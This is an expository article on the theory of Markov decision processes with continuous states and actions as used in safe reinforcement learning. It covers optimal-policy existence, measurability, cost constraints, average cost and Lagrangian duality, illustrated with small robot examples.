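# Continuous State and Action Spaces in Safety Research on Markov Decision Processes

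## Finite Markov decision processes and what they guarantee

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting step by step in an environment that changes partly by chance and partly because of the agent's actions. It is the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Safety researchers also use MDPs to define safety and to prove that a method achieves it. Many of their proofs assume a finite MDP, one with finitely many states and actions. Robots and vehicles do not satisfy that assumption, because positions, speeds and steering angles are real numbers.

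One example is a point robot that moves along a line. At position x it chooses a displacement a, and a random disturbance w, such as a gust or a slipping wheel, shifts it further, in either direction, so its next position is x′ = x + a + w. There is a drop to the left of zero, so x < 0 is unsafe.

### States, policies and values

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build a finite MDP from five parts:

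- a finite set of states s, such as the robot's possible positions;
- a finite set of actions a, such as the displacements it may choose;
- a transition kernel p(·|s,a), the probability distribution of the next state after action a in state s (for the robot, the distribution of w fixes it);
- a reward r(s,a), which they scale to lie between 0 and 1;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

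A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action π(s) in each state, while a randomised policy draws an action with probabilities π(a|s). A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), Ronald Howard showed in 1960 that discounted problems without a final step always have an optimal stationary policy. Intuitively, infinitely many steps remain at every moment, so the time doesn't affect which action is best. With a fixed deadline, the best action generally depends on the time left.

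The value function gives the expected discounted reward from a starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

With rewards between 0 and 1 it never exceeds 1/(1−γ). Splitting the sum into the present step and everything after it gives the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

The optimal value V⋆ satisfies the same equation with a maximum in place of the average over actions:

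V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′) ]

### Cost budgets and state-wise safety

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost c(s,a) and a cost budget d. The agent maximises reward over policies that satisfy E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d. For the robot, the natural cost is 1 for each step at x < 0 and 0 otherwise. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most CMDP methods limit a cumulative cost of this sort.

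State-wise safety instead requires that the robot not enter an unsafe state at any step, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Suppose two policies both have an expected (undiscounted) cost of 0.5 per run. The first dips below zero for a single step in half of all runs, while the second falls in one run out of a hundred and then lies in the drop for fifty steps. Under a CMDP, they are equally safe, though the chance of ever being unsafe is 50% for the first and 1% for the second.

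There is a link in one direction. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality

P(some state of the run is unsafe) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

so a budget of 0.01 on the expected count does keep the chance of any violation below 1%. It can be far stricter than necessary, since it rules out the second policy above. It also relies on an undiscounted count. With γ = 0.9, a single unsafe step that is certain to happen at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the discounted cost. The distinction matters on hardware too: Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, extended their method to limits on collision probability because limits on expected cost are not equivalent to them.

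### Occupancy, Lipschitz constants and total variation

Proofs about MDPs lean on a few further quantities. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ν^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

If γ = 0.9 and a robot spends its first step in one cell and all later steps in another, the cells have occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9.

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. The robot's next position x + a + w has L = 1 as a function of x, because shifting its start two centimetres to the right shifts its end by the same amount.

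The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest gap |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. The measure ignores how close outcomes are to each other, so if a robot is certain to be at 1 metre under P and at 1.001 metres under Q, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum.

### What finiteness guarantees

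Finite MDPs come with five guarantees that authors often use without comment.

1. A best action exists in every state. Finiteness enters at the maximum in the Bellman equation, because one of finitely many numbers must be the largest. As RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, proves, taking a maximising action for V⋆ in every state then gives an optimal policy. With infinitely many actions this can fail: the reward 1 − 1/a for a = 1, 2, 3 and so on has no best a.

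2. Every function is measurable, meaning regular enough to have well-defined probabilities and expectations. Finiteness enters because every subset of a finite set can count as an event without contradiction. Any table that assigns actions to states is therefore a legitimate policy.

3. Value iteration, the standard planning algorithm, is a finite computation. The table of values has S rows, one per state, and each sum over next states has S terms, so with A actions a round takes on the order of S²A operations. Finitely many rounds give a policy as close to optimal as the user likes, though the values themselves need not become exact.

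4. An experimenter with a simulator can sample each state-action pair repeatedly. Finiteness enters because the list of pairs ends. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the plain method: draw N next states for every pair, use the observed frequencies as the transition kernel, and plan as if they were exact. A thousand trials of one robot action with a 20% chance of slipping would put the estimate within about 1.3 percentage points, one standard error.

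5. A CMDP is a finite linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Finiteness enters because there is one unknown, ν(s,a), for each of the SA pairs.

Rewards in a finite MDP are also bounded, because a finite table of numbers has a largest entry. RL Theory's notes list boundedness as the first property lost in infinite spaces, where values can become infinite.

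The linear program, for a starting distribution μ, is to maximise Σ r(s,a) ν(s,a) subject to

Σ c(s,a) ν(s,a) ≤ (1−γ)d, ν(s,a) ≥ 0, and for every state s

Σₐ ν(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ p(s|s′,a′) ν(s′,a′)

The last line is a conservation law requiring the discounted time in a state to equal the contributions from the initial distribution and from transitions into that state. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) explains that dividing ν(s,a) in the solution by the total occupancy of s gives the policy, which may have to randomise. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that if any policy meets the budget, an optimal one exists, because the set of occupancy measures is a compact polytope (a closed, bounded body with flat faces).

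In a two-state example from RL Theory, an agent earns 1 per step while it stays put and ½ per step forever after it leaves. If it stays with probability p at each step, its return is ½·p/(1−γp) + ½·1/(1−γ). This is a curved function of p, but changing variables from p to p/(1−γp), the discounted time the agent spends staying, makes it linear.

### Two rounds of value iteration by hand

A finite version of the robot's line has three cells. Cell −1 represents everything left of zero. A robot that lands there has fallen, stays there and earns nothing. Cell 0 is the edge of the drop, where the robot earns 1 per step. Cell 1 is against a wall, and the robot earns 0.7 per step there. The robot can step left, hold or step right. The disturbance w is −1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The wall stops any move beyond cell 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

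Value iteration starts from a guess, here zero everywhere, and applies the optimality equation over and over:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) Vₖ(s′) ]

In round one the future is worth nothing, so V₁ is just the reward: 0, 1 and 0.7.

In round two, holding at the edge keeps the robot there with probability 0.8 and otherwise lets it fall, so the expected next value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Stepping right gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76, and stepping left gives 0. Holding is best, so V₂(0) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72. In cell 1, stepping left is best, with 0.8 against 0.76 for holding and 0.7 for stepping right, so V₂(1) = 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.42.

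The policy comes from looking ahead one more step, using V₂ for the values of the next states. At the edge, holding is worth 0.8 × 1.72 ≈ 1.38 and stepping right is worth 0.8 × 1.42 + 0.2 × 1.72 ≈ 1.48, so the preferred action changes from holding to stepping right.

| Cell | V₁ | Best action given V₁ | V₂ | Best action given V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (fallen) | 0 | any | 0 | any |
| 0 (edge) | 1 | hold | 1.72 | step right |
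| 1 (wall) | 0.7 | step left | 1.42 | hold |

A robot that follows the policy in the last column never falls, because both of its moves end in cell 0 or cell 1 regardless of the noise. This policy is already optimal, although the values are still far from their limits of 7.84 at the edge and 7.54 at the wall.

The optimal policy is safe here only because of how the rewards happen to be set. If cell 1 gave no reward, the optimal policy would be to hold at the edge, with a 0.2 probability of falling at every step. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable has to add a constraint.

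Each round shrinks the largest error in the table by at least the factor γ; in other words, the update has Lipschitz constant γ when distance means the largest difference between two tables. From this, RL Theory's notes derive the number of rounds that guarantees an error of at most ε:

k ≥ ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ)

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 66 rounds of 27 multiplications each, if one sums over all three next cells for every pair. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of states. RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* shows that any planner that reads its MDP from tables needs on the order of S²A operations in the worst case. The proof uses MDPs in which each state has one good action among many bad ones, so the planner must search the tables to find it.

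### When the position is a real number

Now let x and a be real numbers and let w have a probability density q. The update barely changes on paper:

Vₖ₊₁(x) = maxₐ [ r(x,a) + γ ∫ Vₖ(x + a + w) q(w) dw ]

But the table would need a row for every real number, and no list, even an infinite one, contains them all. A computer can evaluate the update at chosen points, but estimating the values in between requires an assumption. A Lipschitz constant would be enough. If V had L = 5, for example, its values at points 0.01 apart would determine it everywhere to within 0.025. The robot's value function has no such constant across the edge of the drop, where it jumps from 0 to at least 1. Counting samples at each position also fails, because if the noise has a density, the robot has probability zero of landing on exactly the same position twice, so an agent that learns from its own runs never collects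 a second sample there.

A formula can sometimes replace the table. RL Theory notes that when the dynamics are linear, the rewards quadratic and the noise Gaussian, planning reduces to solving some algebraic equations. This doesn't apply to a robot near a cliff, because the cliff makes the dynamics nonlinear and the reward non-quadratic.

Finite MDPs are attractive for safety research because the researcher can compute the optimal policy. If that policy behaves badly, the fault lies in the stated objective and not in a poor approximation. Small test worlds such as the AI Safety Gridworlds make use of this. Reinforcement learning theorists more broadly have a similar motive. Chen and colleagues, for example, restrict themselves to finite MDPs to work in the "cleanest possible settings". In 2022, Gu and colleagues described a substantial literature on CMDPs with tables or linear structure,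 while work on high-dimensional continuous CMDPs was still relatively new.

Physical systems call for a continuous MDP, in which states lie in a subset of R^n, actions lie in a subset of R^m, and time is still discrete. Recent papers often start from this model. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines its CMDP directly on continuous states and actions, with the same expected-cost constraint as in the finite case. The definition is almost unchanged, but each of the five guarantees needs its own argument in the continuous case.

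## When an optimal policy exists

A continuous MDP can lack an optimal policy because some state has no best action, or because no measurable policy picks a best action in every state, even though each state has one.

### States without a best action

Suppose an agent chooses a number a from A = [0,1), which includes 0 but not 1, and receives reward a at each step. Choosing the same a forever has value a/(1−γ). Moving every action halfway towards 1 improves any policy, so no policy is optimal. The supremum of the policies' values, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds, is 1/(1−γ), and the agent can get arbitrarily close to it. With γ = 0.9, the supremum is 10, and always choosing 0.999 has value 9.99. A policy whose value is within ε of the supremum in every state is called ε-optimal.

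The loss of 0.01 is negligible in practice, but the difference between optimal and nearly optimal policies can matter a great deal in a theorem. The statement "every optimal policy keeps a below ½" is vacuously true of this MDP because it has no optimal policies, yet nearly optimal policies choose actions close to 1 almost all the time.

Adding the number 1 to A solves the problem. In general, a best action exists if the action set is compact, which in R^m means closed and bounded, and the quantity to maximise, reward plus discounted future value, is upper semicontinuous in the action, which means it may jump up at a point but not down. By compactness, any sequence of actions whose values approach the supremum has a subsequence that converges to some action in A. By upper semicontinuity, the value of that action is no lower than the supremum.

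At a cliff, semicontinuity depends on which side the edge belongs to. Suppose the point robot moves without noise and earns 1 − x between 0 and 1 but nothing in the drop. Because the drop is x < 0, the robot can stand at exactly 0, which is optimal. If the drop included 0, the robot could always earn more by moving closer to 0, so no policy would be optimal.

Noise with a density removes this difficulty. The expected next value ∫ V(x + a + w) q(w) dw varies continuously with a even where V jumps, because a small change in a only slides the density along slightly. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, describe the same effect in inventory control. If demand is a continuous random variable, the probability of every event varies continuously with the action. For arbitrary demand one has only weak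 continuity, meaning that the expectation of every bounded continuous function varies continuously. (Weak continuity is also a standard condition for approximating a continuous MDP by a grid.)

Dorobantu, Azizzadenesheli and Yue (2021), in *Compactly Restrictable Metric Policy Optimization Problems*, study robots with deterministic dynamics. In their running example x′ = x + tanh(a), the reward is −x² − tanh²(a), and a can be any real number. For a robot at x = 10 with γ = 0.9, the best move would be a full unit towards zero, but tanh(a) stays strictly between −1 and 1, so no action achieves it and no optimal policy exists. One could limit a to [−1,1] and replace the reward with a bounded one. For robots, they prefer to find a compact set of states that is forward-invariant, meaning that suitable controllers never leave it, and to optimise only over controllers that stay inside. Continuous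 rewards are bounded on such a set and an optimal policy exists, so a safety constraint can be used to prove existence. Dorobantu and colleagues point out that finite MDPs satisfy all these conditions, because every finite set is compact and every function on it is continuous.

### Maximising over a continuum of actions

The other obstacle is measurability. Computing a policy's value means averaging over random next states, which requires the probability that V exceeds any given level to be defined. Probability theory cannot handle every subset of the real line consistently, so it uses the Borel sets, which are those built from intervals through complements and countable unions (unions of a finite or infinite list of sets). A function f is Borel measurable if, for every number c, the points where f > c form a Borel set. All continuous functions are Borel measurable.

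Now let f(x,a) be Borel measurable and maximise it over a.

1. With two actions, the maximum exceeds c wherever f(x,1) > c or f(x,2) > c. A union of two Borel sets is Borel.
2. With a list of actions, even an infinite one, the union is countable and still Borel.
3. With an interval of actions, the union has one member for every real number in the interval, and the rules for building Borel sets do not cover it.

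With x on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical axis, the pairs with f(x,a) > c form a region. The projection of this region onto the horizontal axis is the set of states in which some action gives a value above c. The projection of a disc, for example, is an interval. But some Borel sets in the unit square have projections that are not Borel sets, and Bertsekas (2012), in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*, identifies them as the source of the measure-theoretic difficulty. The projections of Borel sets form a larger class, the analytic sets.

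*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) gives an example that goes back to David Blackwell. States and actions both lie in [0,1]. B is a Borel set in the unit square whose projection E onto the state space is not Borel, and the reward is 1 if (x,a) lies in B and 0 otherwise. One round of value iteration, starting from the zero function, gives a function equal to 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. This function is not Borel measurable, but the next round would have to integrate it.

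The same problem arises for policies. Suppose the agent stays in its state x whatever it does. A Borel policy π earns 1 in exactly those states where (x, π(x)) lies in B. These states form a Borel set W inside E. Since E is not Borel, W cannot be all of E, so in at least one state the agent earns nothing when it could have earned 1 at every step. A different Borel policy could earn 1 in that state but would earn nothing in some other state of E. Therefore, for ε below 1, no Borel policy is ε-optimal in every state.

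When the permitted actions depend on the state, an MDP may not even have a Borel policy. Suppose each state x has a nonempty set A(x) of permitted actions. Even if the permitted pairs (x,a) form a Borel set, there may be no Borel function that picks a permitted action in every state. Yu and Bertsekas (2013) cite Blackwell for this in *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control*. So if A(x) contains the safe actions in x, proving that every state has a safe action does not prove that a safe Borel policy exists.

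### Two ways to recover a policy

One repair is to assume more about the MDP, namely that the action set is compact, the reward is bounded and upper semicontinuous, and the transition kernel is weakly continuous. Then the set of state-action pairs with value at least c is closed. Because the action set is compact, projecting this set onto the state space gives a closed set, which is Borel. Each round of value iteration therefore turns an upper semicontinuous function into another one. The policy must then choose among the best actions. If A = [0,1], taking the smallest best action gives a Borel policy. In higher dimensions, measurable selection theorems can be used. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026), for instance, uses the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, which provides a Borel choice when the sets of best actions are nonempty, closed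 and vary measurably with the state. Light shows that the result is a stationary Borel policy that is exactly optimal in every state.

Compactness and semicontinuity guarantee a measurable optimal policy only if the state space is well behaved. *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections* (Burgess and Maitra, 1992) constructs a one-step problem on an unusual metric space. The problem is compact and upper semicontinuous in the paper's sense, and every state has an optimal action, but no Borel measurable policy selects an optimal action in every state.

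The other repair leaves the rewards unchanged and allows more policies. A set is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution, it differs from some Borel set only on a set of probability zero. The Borel set may depend on the distribution. All analytic sets are universally measurable, so the value function in Blackwell's example has well-defined expectations. By the Jankov–von Neumann theorem, for any analytic set of pairs (x,a), there is a universally measurable function that picks, for every x in the set's shadow, an action a with (x,a) in the set. In Blackwell's example, the resulting policy earns 1 everywhere on E. The theorem also guarantees that at least one policy exists when the permitted actions depend on the state, provided the permitted pairs form an analytic set.

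Steven Shreve and Dimitri Bertsekas built a full theory on this idea in the 1970s. For discounted problems with bounded costs, Yu and Bertsekas summarise it as follows. For every ε > 0 there is a deterministic, stationary, universally measurable policy that is ε-optimal in every state, and if each state separately has an optimal policy, one such policy is optimal for all of them. (Whether deterministic policies are still enough under a cost budget is a separate question.)

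Policy iteration, the other classical planning algorithm, can break down in the larger class of universally measurable policies. It alternates between computing the value of the current policy and switching to the best actions given those values. The value function of a universally measurable policy may lack the analytic structure that the selection theorem requires, and then there may be no improved policy to switch to. The same can happen in semicontinuous models, because a Borel policy's value function need not be semicontinuous. Yu and Bertsekas avoid this problem with a hybrid algorithm that replaces the evaluation step with a stopping problem, in which the agent may follow the current policy or stop and incur the current estimate of the optimal cost.

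According to Bertsekas and Shreve's *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, an engineer loses nothing by using only Borel policies if the robot always starts from one known state, because every universally measurable policy then has an equivalent Borel one. If the starting state is random, a Borel policy can be ε-optimal for all starting states except a set of probability zero. The restriction to Borel policies matters only for claims about every state at once.

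| Assumptions | Policies | What exists with discounting and bounded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Compact actions, upper semicontinuous reward, weakly continuous kernel | Borel | A policy optimal in every state |
| Borel reward and kernel, all actions permitted | Borel | A policy ε-optimal from almost every start |
| Borel reward and kernel, all actions permitted | Universally measurable | A policy ε-optimal in every state, and optimal if each state has an optimal policy |
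| Borel reward and kernel, permitted actions vary with the state | Borel | Possibly no policy at all |

### Contraction and unbounded costs

Even without any of this, the Bellman update still shrinks the largest difference between two value functions by the factor γ, as in the finite theory, provided rewards are bounded. Replacing a function f by g changes the discounted future value of each action by at most γ times their largest difference, so the supremum over actions changes by no more than that. This argument doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the finite bound on the number of rounds still holds, although carrying out a round exactly is usually impossible. Light's existence proof combines the contraction with the requirements that the update keep functions within a suitable measurable class and that each update have a measurable maximiser.

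Control engineers often use quadratic costs, which are unbounded. Let the point robot minimise the discounted sum of x² + a², with a any real number and the noise averaging zero. Two value functions can now be infinitely far apart, so the contraction argument fails, and the action set is not compact. Yet there is an optimal policy, and it takes only a few lines to find. Guess that the optimal cost has the form Px² + k. With γ = 0.9, minimising a² + 0.9P(x + a)² gives

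a = −[0.9P/(1 + 0.9P)] x,

and matching the coefficients of x² gives P = 1 + 0.9P/(1 + 0.9P). The positive solution is P ≈ 1.59, so the optimal action is a ≈ −0.59x.

Compactness is unnecessary because very large actions cost too much to be worth considering. For any bound λ, the actions that cost at most λ lie between −√λ and √λ. Feinberg and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They require the cost to be bounded below and lower semicontinuous, the kernel to be weakly continuous, and the actions to have a limit point among the permitted ones whenever the corresponding states converge and the costs stay bounded. The tanh example violates the last requirement because, in a fixed state x, the actions 1, 2, 3 and so on all cost less than x² + 1 but have no limit point.

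One can also measure costs relative to a weight w(x) ≥ 1 that grows with distance. Yu (2020), in *Average Cost Optimality Inequality for Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces*, requires that for every permitted action

|c(x,a)| ≤ ĉ w(x) and E[w(x′)] ≤ λ w(x) + b, with λ < 1.

The second inequality is a Lyapunov-type stability condition. With w = 1 + x², it fails if the robot is allowed to stand still far from zero. Suppose instead that the robot may use only actions that at least halve its distance to zero before the noise is added. Its cost is then at most 3.25w, and the expected next weight is at most w/4 + ¾ + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The optimal action, −0.59x, satisfies this restriction, so the optimal policy is unchanged.

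### Average cost

Discounting gives little weight to late failures, so the designer of a robot that runs for years may prefer to minimize the long-run average cost per step. With finitely many states and actions, a stationary optimal policy always exists for this criterion. Feinberg and colleagues cite several examples with finitely many states but a continuum of actions in which no such policy exists.

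Suppose a robot is blocking a doorway, at a cost of 1 per step. At each step it chooses a speed a from 0 to ½, then reaches its charger with probability a, falls over with probability a², or otherwise stays in the doorway. Once at the charger it incurs no further cost, but after a fall it incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. At a constant speed a > 0, the average cost is the probability that the robot eventually falls, a/(1 + a), which is about 0.09 for a = 0.1 and 0.01 for a = 0.01. Reducing a positive speed always lowers the average cost, because the average ignores how long the trip takes. At a = 0, however, the robot never leaves the doorway and the average cost is 1. Varying the speed doesn't help, since any robot that ever moves has some chance of falling. The infimum of the average cost is therefore zero, but no policy achieves it, so no optimal policy exists.

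With a discount factor, the same robot does have an optimal speed, √((1−γ)/γ), which is ⅓ for γ = 0.9 and about 0.1 for γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the speed approaches zero, and the limit of the optimal policies is the worst policy of all. This is a serious problem for the usual proof technique, which solves the discounted problem and lets γ go to 1. Feinberg and colleagues require, roughly, that the gap between the discounted cost of starting in a given state and that of starting in the best state stay bounded as γ approaches 1. The gap between the floor and the charger is 1/(1−γ), which grows without limit. Any irreversible accident with a lasting cost has this effect if the cost of starting in some other state stays low. The standard theorems are therefore least useful for such accidents, which are the ones that safety researchers worry about most.

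If the gaps do stay bounded, the aim is to find a constant g and a function h ≥ 0 with

g + h(x) ≥ min_a [ c(x,a) + ∫ h(y) p(dy|x,a) ].

If a policy takes the minimising action at each of N steps, adding up the inequalities shows that its expected total cost is at most Ng + h(x). Dividing by N then shows that the long-run average cost is at most g. Researchers use the inequality because it sometimes has a solution when the corresponding equation does not.

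Most such results assume continuity and compactness. Without these assumptions, Huizhen Yu (2019) proved in *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion* that an ε-optimal universally measurable policy always exists if costs are nonnegative, or if they are unbounded but satisfy the weight condition. The policy may need to depend on the time and the starting state as well as the current state. Known counterexamples rule out a stronger general conclusion. In the doorway example, a constant speed of 0.01 comes within 0.01 of the infimum.

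To get the inequality itself, Yu replaces continuity with a majorisation condition. For each state x and each of certain sets of actions, there must be a finite measure ν such that p(D|x,a) ≤ ν(D) for every action a in the set and every event D. The point robot meets this condition if its noise is Gaussian and |a| ≤ 1, because all the possible densities of its next position fit under one curve of finite area. Without noise, the condition fails for a whole interval of actions, because ν would need a mass of at least 1 at each of the infinitely many points the robot could reach. Randomness with a density therefore makes the continuous problem easier, as it did at the edge of the drop. The dynamics and costs may be discontinuous in the state, as they are at a cliff edge.

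Yu (2021), in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies*, also studies when the optimal average cost is the same from almost every starting state. The main condition is that for every set of states with positive measure, some policy reaches it with probability one. A robot that cannot get up after a fall does not meet this condition, because no policy can take it from the floor back to standing.

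### What this means for trained policies

An engineer will never meet a non-Borel policy. A neural network with the usual activation functions computes a continuous function of the state, which is Borel measurable. Motors have limits, so the action set is compact. A simulator draws its noise from finitely many machine numbers, and Bertsekas notes that measurability is not a concern when each transition has only countably many outcomes, because the integrals become sums. Regions described by finitely many polynomial inequalities project onto regions of the same kind, so ordinary models do not produce Blackwell's example either. Learning theorists usually rule out the problem by assumption. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026), for example, assumes a compact action set and a class of value functions whose maximisers are Borel.

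A more practical worry is that an optimal policy exists but no network can equal it. Suppose a robot drives towards a post and must steer left (a = −1) if it is left of centre and right (a = 1) if it is right of centre, while any a between −½ and ½ leads to a collision. The optimal policy jumps at the centre. A continuous policy that steers correctly on both sides must pass through zero somewhere in between, so it collides from some positions. If its Lipschitz constant is 100, these positions include a band at least 0.01 wide. This may hardly matter on average, because by Lusin's theorem a continuous policy can agree with a given Borel policy except on a set of states with arbitrarily small probability. But a continuous policy cannot achieve state-wise safety in every state of this example, however long it is trained.

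Training by gradient descent can also settle on a poor local optimum when the optimal action-value function has several peaks. Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues (2025) found this in *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity*, where they trained networks to choose financial trades. In the same markets, a tree search in the style of AlphaZero consistently found near-optimal strategies.

Many safety claims need no existence theorem. For example, a bound on the expected cost or collision probability of a particular trained network holds whether or not the MDP has an optimal policy. But a claim about what optimal policies do is vacuous if none exists, so it should either be stated under compactness and semicontinuity assumptions or be restated for ε-optimal policies. Concluding that a safe policy exists because each state has a safe action requires a selection theorem.

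Worst-case guarantees are the most demanding. Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, studies a controller that plays against an opponent whose actions it cannot observe. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle the measurability questions involved, so Yu had to add another axiom, analytic determinacy, to show that nearly optimal policies exist without continuity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) avoids the extra axiom by assuming enough continuity and compactness. Under these assumptions, each continuous value function has a measurable best policy and a measurable worst-case transition kernel.

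## Cost constraints, randomised policies and duality

A cost budget can make it worthwhile to act at random. Take a finite MDP with one state and two actions. The first action earns 1 and costs 1, while the second earns nothing and costs nothing. Let the budget be ½ per step, which for γ = 0.9 means a discounted total of d = 5. A deterministic stationary policy repeats one action forever, so it either costs 10, twice the budget, or earns nothing. The best policy flips a fair coin at every step and earns 5 at a cost of 5. (A deterministic policy with a clock could match it by following a suitable timetable, but it would no longer be stationary.)

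Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) note in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* that acting at random is often prohibitive in safety-critical systems. But requiring a deterministic policy makes a finite CMDP much harder to solve. They credit Eugene Feinberg and Dmitri Dolgov with the result that finding the best such policy is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

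The difficulty already arises in a special case where a robot starts in one of n rooms, makes one decision and stops. In each room it can do a job with a certain value and cost, or skip it. For a deterministic policy, choosing the rooms in which to work is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. A randomised policy can do a job with some probability, which corresponds to packing a fraction of an item. The problem is then easy to solve by taking jobs in order of value per unit of cost until the budget runs out, and randomising on the last one.

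Even in larger CMDPs, a single budget requires very little randomisation. The linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible set, where at most S + 1 of the unknowns ν(s,a) are positive, because there are S conservation laws and one budget constraint. Each visited state has at least one positive unknown, so at most one state can have two and require a random choice. If that state is one of a million equally likely rooms, replacing the coin flip there with a fixed action hardly changes the expected reward or cost.

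### When the state can replace the coin

Now let the state s be a number drawn uniformly from [0,1] at every step, with the same two actions. The deterministic stationary rule "take the costly action when s < ½" also earns 5 at a cost of 5. Such a rule can earn more than flipping a coin if the reward depends on the state. If the costly action earns s instead of 1, flipping a coin earns ¼ per step on average, while taking the costly action when s > ½ earns ⅜. No randomised policy within the budget earns more than ⅜.

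Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, proved that deterministic policies suffice whenever the MDP is non-atomic, meaning that for the starting distribution μ and the transition kernel p,

μ({x}) = 0 and p({y}|x,a) = 0 for all states x and y and all permitted actions a.

Under this condition, with discounting, bounded rewards and any finite number of bounded costs, every policy, even one that randomises or depends on the history, has a deterministic stationary counterpart with exactly the same expected reward and costs. Therefore, if a non-atomic CMDP has an optimal policy, it has a deterministic one. The theorem also covers undiscounted tasks that eventually end, provided the expected time left after step n shrinks to zero uniformly over all policies.

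Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected reward and cost, and the set of these points is the value image. In the one-state example, the deterministic policies give only two points, (0,0) and (10,10), while randomised policies fill the line segment between them. When the state is uniform, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 moves a deterministic policy's point along the whole segment. Feinberg and Piunovskiy's proof generalises this by showing that one can move continuously between any two deterministic policies, so the points of all deterministic policies form a connected set. With a single criterion, this set is an interval and therefore convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points. Induction on the number of criteria extends this to several criteria.

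The theorem fixes the starting distribution, which matters for safety because removing the randomness from a policy can concentrate the risk on particular states. Under the rule s < ½, the expected cost is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 for a run that starts in the left half and 4.5 for a run that starts in the right half, so it is 5 only on average. The coin-flipping policy has an expected cost of 5 from every start.

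The theorem guarantees that the deterministic policy is measurable, but not that it is simple enough to be predictable in practice. For example, the rule "take the costly action if the tenth decimal digit of s is even" is deterministic and meets the budget, yet it looks like a coin flip to an observer with ordinary instruments. An engineer who wants determinism for traceability needs a simpler rule.

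A deterministic simulator violates the non-atomic condition because it sends each state and action to a single next state with probability one. A random starting state does not always compensate. Suppose a robot with the same two actions and budget of 5 as before starts at a uniformly random position, then returns to its dock and stays there. A deterministic policy that takes the costly action at the dock incurs a cost of at least 9. A deterministic policy that avoids it there can take it only in the first step, so it earns at most 1, while a randomised policy can earn 5.

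Noise does not always remove atoms from the transition kernel either. If a wall stops the point robot at x = 1, then under Gaussian noise the robot lands at exactly 1 with positive probability, so its kernel has an atom. A programmer could remove the atom by appending a fresh random number to the state at every step, but a policy that uses this number to choose actions is in effect randomised.

Continuous actions can also remove the need to randomise. If the robot in the first example could choose any speed a between 0 and 1, with reward a and cost a, a constant speed of ½ would do as well as the coin. More generally, if the dynamics are linear, the reward is concave (it curves downwards) and the cost is convex (it curves upwards), then even without noise, replacing random actions by their averages never lowers the expected reward or raises the expected cost.

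### Putting a price on cost

Most algorithms for CMDPs replace the budget with a price. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, define the Lagrangian

L(π,λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d),

where V_r and V_c are the expected discounted reward and cost. For a fixed λ, maximising it is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, to which any standard method applies. The maximum, D(λ), is never below the best reward achievable within the budget, because a policy that stays within the budget loses nothing from the extra term. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as small as possible. It is a convex problem with one unknown per budget, however large the state space. The difference between the smallest upper bound and the best achievable reward is the duality gap.

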